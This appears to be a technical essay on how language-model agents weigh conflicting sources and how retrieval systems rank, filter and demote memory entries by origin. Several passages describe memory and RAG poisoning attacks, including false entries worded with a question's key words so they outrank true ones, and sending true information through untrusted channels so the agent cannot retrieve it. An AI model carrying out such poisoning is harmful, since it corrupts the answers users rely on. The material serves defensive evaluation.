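The human experts' advantage came more from their expertise than from being human. Friends had about as much influence as other language models. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers, and the four models being tested changed their answers on only 4% to 13% of items. When they did change, they moved towards the human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the task, but towards a friend only 28% to 40%. Bajaj and Tiganj didn't include an expert machine, so their results don't show how much of the human expert's advantage would remain against one.

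Authorship labels have a large effect on how language models judge literary style. In a preprint, *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had 13 models compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with GPT-4 versions and pick the one that better matched a given style. The models chose the GPT-4 passage 49% of the time without labels, 30% with correct labels, and 64% with the labels swapped. The 34-point difference between correct and swapped labels compares with 14 points among 556 human participants. The labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar pattern, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. However, judgments of style have no correct answer, and a model that marks down a pastiche because it is labeled as machine-written might not do the same for a factual claim, such as a date.

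An experiment with bets seems at first to contradict these findings. In Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, eight models from mid-2024, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. On a scale from 1 to 100, every model gave the human the higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by each, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better predictor in half the trials. This time the models tended to choose the algorithm, often even when it had the worse record. In 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, they were significantly more likely to pick the better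 predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the human.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. Bajaj and Tiganj gave their models only a label to judge reliability by, whereas the bet came with a countable track record. The machines also differed. An "algorithm" that forecasts airport traffic has a better reputation than a chatbot answering a reading question, and in a check by Bo and colleagues, the models' stated trust rose from "LLM agent" to "algorithm" to "expert algorithm". No single experiment has varied all of these factors, so this explanation remains tentative.

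The age of the models matters at least as much. Bo and colleagues repeated both parts in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, and the pattern largely vanished or reversed. Average ratings for humans and algorithms were close, and where a model rated one higher, it was more often the algorithm. The newer models mostly bet on whoever had the better record. According to the fitted regressions, a smaller model's chance of betting correctly on a stronger human rose from about 31% to about 93%. The newer models may still lean towards algorithms in their bets, but the estimate falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The claim that models rate people as more trustworthy but bet on algorithms therefore describes models from 2024. For an operator, the more useful finding is that current models can use a short track record when the prompt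 contains one.

A model's stated preferences between sources do not reliably predict its actual preferences, even within one generation of models. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was significant in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues found that the match between stated and actual preferences varied widely by model and type of source. For example, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but in practice gave more weight to those with more. An audit of these preferences therefore has to use the kind of prompt that the agent will see in use.

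### The user's claim against the database

The most common conflict in a support chat is between what the customer has just said and what the search returned. The peer-reviewed paper *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied this conflict in six widely used models across a range of tasks. The models tended to favour the user's version, even when it was false, which the paper calls authority bias.

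Its remedy, Conflict Detection Enhanced Query, is applied before the model answers. It first finds the sentences and individual facts on which the user and the database disagree. It then assesses the credibility of the conflicting paragraphs and expands the query so that the model can detect the false text. Li and colleagues report that this made RAG significantly more robust compared with widely used alternatives.

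This may be consistent with the ranking that put individuals below institutions, because the individuals in that ranking were strangers named in a table header, whereas a user writes the prompt and sets the task. A model trained to follow its user may adopt the user's premise for reasons unrelated to the user's credibility. Recording only the final answer doesn't show whether the model obeyed the user or trusted them.

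Both tendencies are sometimes right. The agent should rely on the billing record for what the plan covers, but on the customer for how she wants to be contacted. Making the model always favor the database would correct its errors about the plan but cause errors about her contact preferences. In Li and colleagues' method, the explicit search for a conflict is the step worth keeping, because it lets the application look up the bill or ask the customer before the model chooses an answer without mentioning the conflict.

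### A tool result against plain text

An agent's own guess can come back from memory as a tool result, with an identifier and a timestamp, as if the agent had looked it up. If models gave tool results more weight because of their form, storing a guess would be enough to make a model trust it more. Bronder (2026) tested this in three small studies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reported in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* Bronder is an independent researcher who has not released the raw data.

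In an artificial task, the model had to report the colour code of a named item by answering AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or answer ABSTAIN if the context gave no sufficient basis. Bronder planted a code somewhere in the conversation, and in most trials it was wrong. The first study, on 9 August 2026, compared four versions of the conversation. The model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result named the item, in none of 22 valid trials when an earlier assistant message named it, and in none of 24 trials when nothing named it. Bronder repeated the main comparison four days later, with the analysis fixed in advance, and again found a difference. The model gave the false code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and in none of 24 with the assistant message (p = 0.0047).

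These numbers could reflect the prompt rather than any special authority of tool results, because the prompt had told the model to retrieve a particular record and only the tool result answered that request. The third study reduced the tool result's advantage but didn't remove it. The prompt still told the model to retrieve the record that arrived as a tool result, but it also announced a second record, in plain text right after the tool result, and told the model to inspect both. Bronder varied which of the two records named the item. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result named the item, and in 60 of 60 when the plain text did.

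This shows that the model can adopt an unsupported claim even when it doesn't arrive as a tool result. It also doesn't support the idea that tool results inherently outrank text, since the tool result had no advantage over text that the prompt had introduced as a record. The two may still differ, because plain text had already reached 100%, which left no room for the tool result to do better. The result also doesn't show that assistant messages are harmless, because the one in the first two studies was competing with an instruction to fetch something else. The important factor seems to have been whether the prompt presented the text as the thing to consult, and an agent's search of its memory presents the text it retrieves in that way.

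The first study also included a direct test of a warning label. In its fourth version, the tool result came in a wrapper with ten extra fields, including one that gave the support status as "unchecked" and one that warned that retrieval is not verification. When the planted code was false, the model gave it in 15 of 24 trials with the wrapper and 14 of 24 without. When the code happened to be correct, the model gave it in 3 of 12 trials with the wrapper and 11 of 12 without. Because the model had no way to tell a true code from a false one, it makes more sense to combine these results than to conclude that the label suppressed only true answers. Overall, the model used the record in 18 of 36 trials with the wrapper and 25 of 36 without. The difference may reflect a modest increase in caution, or chance.

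Letting the model check made far more difference. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that returned the correct code. The model called it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. Calling the tool carried no penalty and never failed, which is seldom true of a real system, and the prompt also differed in other ways. Still, where a system of record exists, a lookup seems likely to help more than a more elaborate label.

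Adoptions also fell from 14 of 24 trials in the first run to 7 of 24 in the second, four days later. The model's name and the settings were the same, and Bronder couldn't determine the cause. With so few trials, the fall could be due to chance. Two tests applied afterwards gave p = 0.08 and p = 0.02. An operator who had measured a label's effect in the first run could not have assumed the same figure for the second.

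### Source preferences in newer agents

Newer models still have source preferences. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, as they searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. Across 4,822 requests, it compared items from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three categories, and these sites were largely the same across models.

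The agent's preference for certain sites could outweigh quality. When two items differed by a single requirement and the agent picked exactly one of them, it usually picked the better one. But when the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, it picked the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were swapped, it picked the worse item 2% of the time.

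To isolate the label's effect, Song and colleagues took pairs of equally suitable items and swapped the sites shown for them, keeping titles and descriptions fixed. In all 36 combinations of model and domain, the models picked an item more often when it carried the favoured site's address. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the difference was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. The difference varied widely even within one model. For Llama-4-Scout, it was 49 points for products and under 3 for hotels.

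Such a preference can develop from training on fair judgements. The researchers trained three small models on pairs of products, always marking the product that better met the request as preferred. They attached invented shop names so that one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs. When the models then compared equally good products, they picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time. If the shop had the better product in 20% of the training pairs, they picked it 25% to 29% of the time in the same test. The models had learned something like a reliability score for each shop. Such a score is useful when a description leaves out the price, but it can mislead the models when a product is an exception to the shop's record.

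In two studies, telling language models to discount a source label did little to reduce its influence. Khan and colleagues used news stories about 3,855 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and at times increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Song and colleagues told five models that the web address had no relation whatsoever to a product's price. The share of picks from the favoured site, which ranged from 69% to 96%, rose or fell by about one percentage point.

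More specific instructions had more effect. When Song and colleagues instead told the models that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap, the favoured site's share fell by 7 to 23 points. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions lowered the share by 3 to 28 points. In a separate shopping test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time, and 70% when told to prioritise price. Giving a model another reason to choose seems easier than making it ignore one. "Forum posts about tariffs are often out of date" may therefore work better in a prompt than "do not be influenced by the source", though none of these studies tested the first wording.

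### Whether a label can serve as a trust weight

Suppose checks show that billing notes are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no facts and forum posts 60%. If a billing note and a forum post disagree, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the billing note should be 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1. That is a probability of 86%, so the labels should move an undecided model by 36 points. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, untrained Gemma-3-4B preferred a government office over a social media user by an average of 3.4 points, which would move an undecided model to about 53%. Another model might move by 30 points on the same labels, and the operator can't set the size of the shift by changing a label's wording.

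Other features of a text can also affect a model's reliance on it more than the named source does. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a correct current value, such as the room for a meeting, alongside an outdated note with a different one. They varied the note's date, its stated source, its position and whether a heading marked it as notes. In the two larger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, an official-sounding source raised reliance on the outdated note by 12 and 14 points, while a date newer than the current value's raised it by 52 and 56. Removing the heading raised reliance by 23 to 39 points across the four models. These figures are averages over all settings of the other features, and much larger models may behave differently.

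A source label usually shifts a model's answer towards the more reputable source, and removing it can make answers worse, so applications should keep it. But a label can't serve as a trust weight, because the size of the shift depends on the model, the topic, the date and the number of copies. An operator who wants billing notes to count six times as much as forum posts has to apply that factor outside the model, before the entries reach the prompt.

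## Ranking retrieved entries by origin

An application can take account of origin when it chooses which entries to place in the prompt. It fetches more candidates than it needs by similarity, gives each one a new score that also reflects its origin, and keeps the K entries with the highest scores. The simplest such score is a weighted sum:

score(e) = w_s × sim(q, e) + w_t × τ(e)

Here τ(e) is a trust value between 0 and 1 that depends only on the entry's origin, and w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. The product w_t × τ(e) is the origin's trust weight. Many systems add other terms, such as one for the entry's age.

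### The lead a less trusted entry needs

Suppose entry a has a higher trust value than entry b. Then b outranks a only if

w_s × sim(q, b) + w_t × τ(b) > w_s × sim(q, a) + w_t × τ(a)

Moving the trust terms to the right and dividing by w_s gives

sim(q, b) − sim(q, a) > w_t × (τ(a) − τ(b)) / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin. If b's lead in similarity is larger than the margin, b wins despite its lower trust value.

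Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, describes a working example, the open-source memory system Aegis. It gives ordinary messages from the user a trust value of 0.7, and gives web pages, tool results and text from other agents a value of 0. The default weights were w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60, or 0.175. Karunanidhi also tried 0.35 and 0.45, which give a margin of 0.544. (The preprint's text prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its chart and results agree with the version above.)

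The table below applies both settings to the customer's question about roaming in Switzerland. The similarities are illustrative.

| Entry | Similarity | Trust value | Score at 0.15 and 0.60 | Score at 0.35 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum: "They dropped Switzerland from that plan in January." | 0.84 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.378 |
| Customer: "My plan covers Switzerland." | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.477 | 0.524 |
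| Customer: "I'm flying to Zurich in May." | 0.46 | 0.7 | 0.381 | 0.452 |
| Customer: "Please send my bills by email." | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.321 | 0.407 |

If the prompt has room for three entries, the default setting ranks the forum post first. The higher setting replaces it with a request about bills, although the forum post may be the only entry that reflects the current terms. Multiplying the similarity by a weight, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did, can have the same effect. With weights of 0.95 for the customer and 0.40 for the forum, the post scores 0.336 and the request about bills scores 0.342.

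### Poisoning a memory with plain false statements

Karunanidhi tested both settings against poisoning, which means placing false or harmful entries in a knowledge base so that an agent will use them. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, each with its own store of about 250 chat exchanges. For each question, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it using the question's key words. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false entries put the number at 15. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the corpus. They contained no instructions to the agent and were not tuned to the search system. They carried the "untrusted" label, while the genuine conversation had a trust value of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 5 then answered from the 15 highest-scoring entries.

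| Knowledge base | Accuracy | Utility retained | False entries among those retrieved | Questions with a false entry in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, origin ignored | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, weights 0.15 and 0.60 | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, weights 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

Utility retained is the accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy of the clean, undefended system. Most security studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the answer the attacker wanted. A useless memory that returned nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would score poorly on utility retained.

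Aegis also screens content before storing it, but this screening rejected none of the 360 false entries. In a separate test, the full version of the screen, which includes a language model, caught 83% of the hidden instructions and flagged only 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. A wrong number of playlists, however, looks just like a right one, so a screen can't detect the error without the correct answer. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, likewise found that existing defences against injected instructions do not cover memory poisoning.

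The results at retrieval depended mostly on whether the margin exceeded the false entries' lead in similarity over the genuine evidence. That lead was 0.32, well over the default margin of 0.175, and the default setting had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.80). The higher setting's margin of 0.544 exceeded the lead, and a false entry came first for only 2% of questions. Accuracy improved significantly (p = 0.0015), but the agent still answered only 57 questions correctly, compared with 102 from the clean store. The false entries still did harm after losing first place because the model reads all 15 retrieved entries, which included an average of 1.3 of the three false ones.

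The preprint's author works for the company that makes Aegis but reports that the product's default setting had no effect, which counts in the preprint's favour.

### When honest entries have the low label

In that experiment only false entries had the untrusted label, so the label effectively revealed which entries were false. Karunanidhi therefore built two more stores with the same 120 questions.

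In one of them, harmless entries labelled untrusted made up 18.7% of the corpus. The false entries were the same as before, so about 94% of untrusted entries were harmless. The higher setting raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. The 0.700 is an upper bound, as Karunanidhi says, because none of the relabelled harmless entries contained an answer, so dropping them lost no answers and may have removed distractions. It is unclear whether this explains why accuracy was so much higher than the 0.475 in the first experiment, because the results for this store don't include the share of retrieved entries that were false.

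The other store contained no false entries, but the entries with the answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 when the ranking ignored origin to 0.042 (five of 120 questions) at the higher setting, where no entry with an answer reached the top 15 for any question. The system thus retained only 5% of its utility, even without an attack. At this setting, the model said in 96% of its answers that it lacked the information, which is much better than making something up.

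A milder version of this extreme case could easily occur. An operator might label all web pages as untrusted, including the page where it announces changes to its plans. Karunanidhi reasons that the loss is proportional, so if 10% of the evidence arrives through untrusted channels, the agent can no longer answer about 10% of the questions it could have answered. An attacker could also exploit the rule by sending true information through an untrusted channel so that the agent can't retrieve it.

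### Whether a better weight exists

Karunanidhi concludes that an additive trust term has no usable setting when similarities are distributed as they were in these tests, because a weight large enough to resist an attacker who can shape the wording is also large enough to exclude untrusted entries. The experiments covered only two settings besides zero, on one system with one embedding model and one answering model. A ratio of w_t to w_s just above 0.46 would have overcome a lead of 0.32. For example, a w_t of 0.25 and a w_s of 0.50 give a margin of 0.35, but the experiments did not include this setting.

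Part of the claim follows from arithmetic, because entries with the same trust value get the same trust weight, which leaves similarity to decide their order. If a false forum post is closer to the question than a true one, no value of w_t can put the true post ahead. The same is true of multiplied weights, and of any ranking that uses only similarity and the trust value. A trust weight can help evidence from a more trusted channel rank higher, but it can't separate true entries from false ones within a channel.

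Whether honest untrusted entries disappear from the results depends on how the similarities are distributed. An untrusted entry with similarity s stays in the top K as long as fewer than K entries outscore it. A trusted entry outscores it if its similarity is above s minus the margin, and another untrusted entry does if its similarity is above s. For example, an honest forum post might have a similarity of 0.70 in a store with 250 trusted entries, with a margin of 0.35 and K = 15. If the trusted similarities follow a bell curve centred on 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08, about 242 of them exceed 0.35 and the post drops out of the top 15. If the curve is centred on 0.15 instead, only one or two do, and the post stays.

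At the higher setting, one trusted entry with a similarity above roughly 0.5 is enough to keep an untrusted entry out of first place, but it takes 15 such entries to keep it out of the top 15. Karunanidhi overstates the effect in the preprint, arguing that a single such entry makes it impossible for an untrusted entry to rank. In fact, 44% of the false entries kept a place at that setting.

I still expect the conclusion to hold, but the better argument for it is that a wide spread of similarities also protects false entries.

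If the honest post at 0.70 stays in the top 15, any false post from the same channel with a higher similarity stays too. Across the two stores, the higher setting kept 44% of the false entries and none of the honest untrusted evidence, because the false entries used the question's words. An attacker who tuned the wording would increase the false entries' advantage in similarity.

A middle setting would probably protect some questions and not others, because the lead held by false entries was not 0.32 for every question. At a margin of 0.175, false entries lost first place for 13% of questions, and at 0.544 they still kept it for 2%. Testing a range of settings would show how much a compromise could recover. This needn't be expensive, since the four runs on the two mixed stores cost $11.22 in model fees.

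A small trust weight may still help break near-ties. With a margin of 0.175, a customer's statement ranks above a forum post that is only slightly closer to the question, but a much closer post still ranks first. These experiments didn't measure that benefit because their false entries were far from a tie.

### Hard filters

A hard filter removes every entry below a fixed trust value, however similar it is to the question. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a review of 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, separates ranking, which only puts entries in order, from such gating decisions, which must pass an entry, block it or refer it for further checks. In the Swiss example, a filter that blocks public posts removes the forum post whether or not it is right.

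Filters can stop an attack completely if the labels are correct. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a study of agents with limited on-device memory, attacks using two to fifteen poisoned entries succeeded about 80% of the time without a provenance check and never with one. The study describes the zero success rate as structural because the check scored every injected entry below the threshold. This confirms that the filter follows its rule, but not that such a rule suits a store where outsiders also contribute useful entries.

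A filter is much less dependable when a model sets the trust value by reading the content. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested this with a health records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect trust score of 1.0, although 54 of those 82 were poisoned. A retrieval filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of the poisoned entries.

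Moving the threshold doesn't always help. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG, a filter that judges documents by their content, on 1,157 questions with no attack under way. Accuracy was 29.1% without the filter and 3.3% without any documents. Even at the most permissive threshold, the filter removed 64% of the retrieved documents and accuracy fell to 12.6%. Stricter thresholds lowered accuracy further. TrustRAG doesn't use origin, so these figures don't carry over to origin filters, but anyone who deploys a filter of either kind should first test it on ordinary questions at a range of thresholds.

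Measuring accuracy alone can also miss what a filter withholds. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on harmless conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues, with 255 questions and three runs of each condition. One defence asked a model to judge each retrieved entry on its own and drop suspicious ones. It dropped only 2.2% of the entries it judged, but this affected 14.9% of the questions, and a blind audit found a reason in the content for just 2 of 50 sampled drops. Accuracy changed by +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8. A separate provenance check blocked nothing and did no harm, but only because LoCoMo doesn't record origins and the software treated every turn as the user's. This result doesn't show how much harm a provenance check would do in a real store.

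### A quota for untrusted entries

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the additive term with a quota, a limit on how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted channels. Untrusted entries could then neither dominate the prompt nor disappear from it. The preprint doesn't test the quota, so readers have to infer its merits from the existing figures.

The Swiss example works well when one of three places is open to untrusted entries. The prompt contains the forum post, the customer's statement and her travel plans, so the model receives the conflicting information, and the application can check the bill. In the store where all the answers were labelled untrusted, a quota of three in 15 would have kept the three most similar untrusted entries. These would probably have contained many of the answers, though some questions need evidence from several sessions.

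The quota looks less effective against false entries than the proposal suggests. Each question's three false entries took three of the 15 places, so a quota of three would have changed nothing. A quota of one would have left one false entry, or 6.7% of the retrieved entries, not much less than the 8.8% at the higher setting. Because the false entries were the most similar, that one place would usually have gone to a false entry even if an honest untrusted entry was available.

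A quota on entries from weak sources may still be worthwhile, because Schuster and colleagues found that repetition sways models, and a quota limits repetition from a weak source. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three entries, 20% with five and 38% with ten. This supports a quota only indirectly, because they varied the total number of entries and used a single pair of patient records.

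### Filtering by the authority of the source

Yao and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a fixed number of documents from the most authoritative sources. Unlike a filter with a cutoff, it always returns something, even when every source is obscure. The number kept made little difference. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 77% when the filter kept only the most authoritative document and 73% when it kept the top five. Keeping only the most relevant document instead was worse than using no filter for four of the five models, and it reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 51% to 38%.

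When Yao and colleagues had models score lists of websites, adding text from the pages usually made the scores agree less with PageRank. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63. PageRank measures prominence, not accuracy, but the result is a reason to score a source separately from its text.

This method suits web search better than agent memory. It could rank the operator's website above a forum, but a customer's chat messages have no web address, and the same store may contain both her statement and the agent's guess. The method can also drop a correct post from an obscure site when enough prominent pages are available.

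### Answering from each source separately

The methods so far decide which entries the model reads together. An alternative is to have the model answer from each source alone and then combine the answers. RA-RAG, the system introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, searches each source separately and lets the model reply "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant. It discards answers that the retrieved text doesn't support, groups answers with the same meaning, and picks the group with the largest total weight. With N sources, a source with estimated reliability r gets the weight

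v = N × r − 1

Suppose the customer's reliability is 0.8, the forum's 0.6 and the agent's own notes' 0.55. With three sources, the weights are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.65, and "covered" beats "not covered" 2.05 to 0.8. The agent's note shouldn't count as a separate vote because it is based on a remark by the customer, but "covered" still wins 1.4 to 0.8 without it. If the operator dropped Switzerland in January, that answer is wrong. But unlike a filter, the vote gives the application both answers and a measure of the disagreement, which it can use to decide when to look up the bill.

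RA-RAG limits the extra model calls by going through the sources in order of reliability and stopping once it has enough relevant answers. This can exclude a correct but poorly rated source from the vote.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) use one model to answer the query from each document separately and another to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. They keep the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and prefer higher-ranked documents if two sets are equally large. They prove that the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks quickly as the number of documents grows, provided that at most one fifth are malicious and the contradiction checks rarely fail. They also report good accuracy when there is no attack, and criticise RobustRAG, an earlier voting method, for losing accuracy in that case.

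Karunanidhi's false entries made up exactly one fifth of those retrieved, but the guarantee would help little there. It assumes that honest documents contradict the malicious ones, but most entries in an agent's memory are unrelated to the question. If one entry gives the number of playlists as 20, three give it as 15 and eleven are unrelated, the largest consistent set consists of the three false entries and the eleven unrelated ones. Counting votes by channel instead of by entry would give the three false entries a single vote.

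Adding models to the vote doesn't solve this, because they may all read the same false entry. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which combines trust based on provenance with a vote among models from several vendors, claims to handle a single poisoned document only under a limiting condition.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every new claim. Each claim has a reliability, limited by the channel it came from. Hedged wording can lower the reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's limit. In a simulation with 400 trials per setting, four trusted claims outweighed 50 false ones from a channel with a limit of 0.2. A simple majority vote failed once there were ten false claims.

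The update rule explains both this success and its drawback. With two possible values, a claim of reliability r has the likelihood ratio r / (1 − r), as in the earlier calculations. At r = 0.2 the ratio is 0.25, so each false claim lowers the odds of the value it asserts and makes the true value more probable. At r = 0.6 the ratio is 1.5, and 50 false claims multiply the odds of the false value by more than 600 million. This fits Singh's finding that the protection holds up to a limit of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

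But a true claim from a channel with a limit of 0.3 also counts as evidence against itself, because the formula treats a cautious trust weight as the channel's accuracy. When Singh sent correct updates through such a channel, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest condition. A limit of 0.5 would make the channel's claims neutral on a question with two possible values, so they could not overturn a trusted belief, even a wrong one.

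## Setting different demotion thresholds for different sources

A trust weight affects an entry's rank in a single search. An operator also has to decide what happens to an entry that keeps turning out wrong, and whether to allow a customer's statement more errors before demotion than the agent's own guess.

The mildest form of demotion lowers an entry's rank, so the agent still finds the entry when nothing better matches. In quarantine, the entry stays in the knowledge base, but the agent doesn't use it in answers until a check confirms it. Retirement ends its use for questions about the present, though the agent may keep the text to answer questions about the past or to undo a mistake. Deletion goes further and is often unwise, because if the agent deletes a wrong guess but keeps the conversation behind it, the next round of consolidation may write the same guess again, with no record that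 it failed before.

### The threshold as a ratio of losses

Let p be the estimated probability that an entry is true, L_false the loss from using a false entry, and L_lost the loss from dropping a true one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Keeping the entry then costs (1 − p) × L_false on average, and dropping it costs p × L_lost. Keeping is at least as good when

(1 − p) × L_false ≤ p × L_lost

which rearranges to

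p ≥ L_false / (L_false + L_lost)

The right-hand side is the demotion threshold. It is 0.5 when the two losses are equal, and 0.25 when the loss from dropping a true entry is three times the loss from using a false one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so the operator can measure both in minutes, money or complaints.

The case for a stricter machine threshold is that L_lost often depends on origin. An agent that drops its own summary of a document can write another one from the document. If it drops something a customer said in a chat, it has to ask her again, and she may have forgotten. A public post usually falls in between, because the agent can fetch it again if the page is still online. This argument depends on how hard an entry is to recover, so it would hold even if models and customers were equally accurate.

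### A worked example

A customer tells the mobile operator's agent, "Restarting my phone brings the signal back when I'm abroad." From a later chat, the agent infers, "Choosing a network by hand probably brings her signal back." Either fix may work on one trip and fail on the next, so an entry's reliability here is the share of times its fix works.

A Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), describes uncertainty about such a share with two numbers that behave like counts of past successes and failures. Its mean is a/(a + b). Each confirmation adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Suppose the operator's records justify starting user statements of this kind at Beta(8, 2) and machine inferences at Beta(5, 5). A useless fix wastes the same amount of time whether it came from the customer or the machine, so L_false is 1 for both. The penalty for losing the customer's statement is 3, and the penalty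 for losing the inference is 0.5.

| | Customer's statement | Agent's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Demotion threshold | 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 | 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667 |
| Estimate after one confirmation and four failures | 9/15 = 0.60 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Result | Kept | In quarantine |

The inference starts below its threshold, so it goes into quarantine as soon as the agent writes it. Without any failures, it needs five confirmations to leave quarantine, since (5 + 5)/(10 + 5) is 0.667. The confirmations have to be independent of one another. The customer's report that the fix worked would count as one. Repetition by the agent of its own note would not count, nor would agreement with the rest of the store, because the majority view there can be false.

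Quarantine can also become permanent by accident, because an agent that never suggests a quarantined fix never finds out whether it works. The operator therefore has to allow some way of testing the fix, such as having the agent offer it openly as a guess once the customer has tried everything else.

### How a lenient threshold goes wrong

The customer's statement has the opposite problem. It survives 22 failures even if nothing ever confirms it, because 8/(10 + 22) is exactly 0.25. An agent that has recommended the same useless restart 22 times has a bad rule, however harmful it is to lose a user's statement.

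The weight of the starting estimate is part of the problem. Beta(8,2) counts as ten earlier observations. Beta(4,1) has the same mean but counts as only five, and the statement would survive 11 failures with it. An operator who has no real records to support a starting estimate should give it little weight.

Beta counts also respond too slowly when an entry states a fixed fact, such as whether the customer's phone has a second SIM slot. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. If a check is right 80% of the time, each failed check divides the odds by 4, so two failures leave odds of 1 to 4. That is a probability of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25. Similarly, a single confirmation raises a machine inference from 0.5 to 0.8 and takes it out of quarantine. The five confirmations and 22 failures in the example therefore depend on the Beta model as much as on the thresholds.

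The formula also assumes that the agent can only keep or drop an entry, when it can often ask. If asking settles the matter at a cost of k, it is the cheapest choice when

k / L_lost < p < 1 − k / L_false

With k = 0.3, asking is best between 0.1 and 0.7 for the customer's statement, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the inference. The statement falls to 0.667 after its second failure, so the agent should ask the customer whether restarting still helps. The new inference, at 0.5, is below its range, so the agent leaves it in quarantine without asking. The upper limit is the same for both entries because it depends only on the harm a false entry does.

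### Counting the same suspicion twice

The threshold should reflect the losses from mistakes, while doubts about a source's reliability belong in the starting estimate. Suppose an operator distrusts model inferences, so it starts them at 0.5 instead of 0.8 and also raises the threshold for keeping them to 0.667. The losses are the same as for user statements: 1 for keeping a false entry and 3 for dropping a true one. At 0.5, keeping an inference has an expected loss of 0.5 and dropping it has an expected loss of 1.5, so the higher threshold triples the expected loss. A trust term in the ranking score can penalise the entry a third time for the same reason.

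A stricter threshold is legitimate when it corrects a score that overstates reliability. Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, studied a pipeline at Meta that extracts claims about a user from the user's existing content before any conversation. They ran it on 100 synthetic personas and got 4,715 claims, each with a category and the extracting model's confidence. A second model judged that the source supported 77.9% of claims about values and beliefs, compared with 96.2% of all other claims. Its instructions required evidence of the principle itself for a value claim, so a person's activities alone didn't count.

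With one confidence threshold for every category, 6.2% of stored claims were unsupported, compared with 4.0% with a threshold for value claims only. The two rules stored about the same share of claims (82% and 80%). Nobody had already lowered the confidence scores of value claims, so the threshold didn't penalize them twice. If losses were equal across categories, the operator could get a similar benefit by measuring how often claims at each confidence level are supported in each category, then applying one threshold to the measured probabilities.

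The rule also dropped many supported claims, which the headline figures don't show. The reported averages imply that it dropped about nine in ten value claims, and that the judge had found support for about 77% of those it dropped. By the cost formula, that is worthwhile only if storing an unsupported claim does more than three times as much harm as losing a supported one. Owolabi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest share of supported claims while keeping at least 80% of all claims, without setting any losses. However, the estimated share of important facts that the memory still covered fell only from 85% to 83%, whereas it was 70% under the single threshold, so most of the dropped claims were probably redundant or minor.

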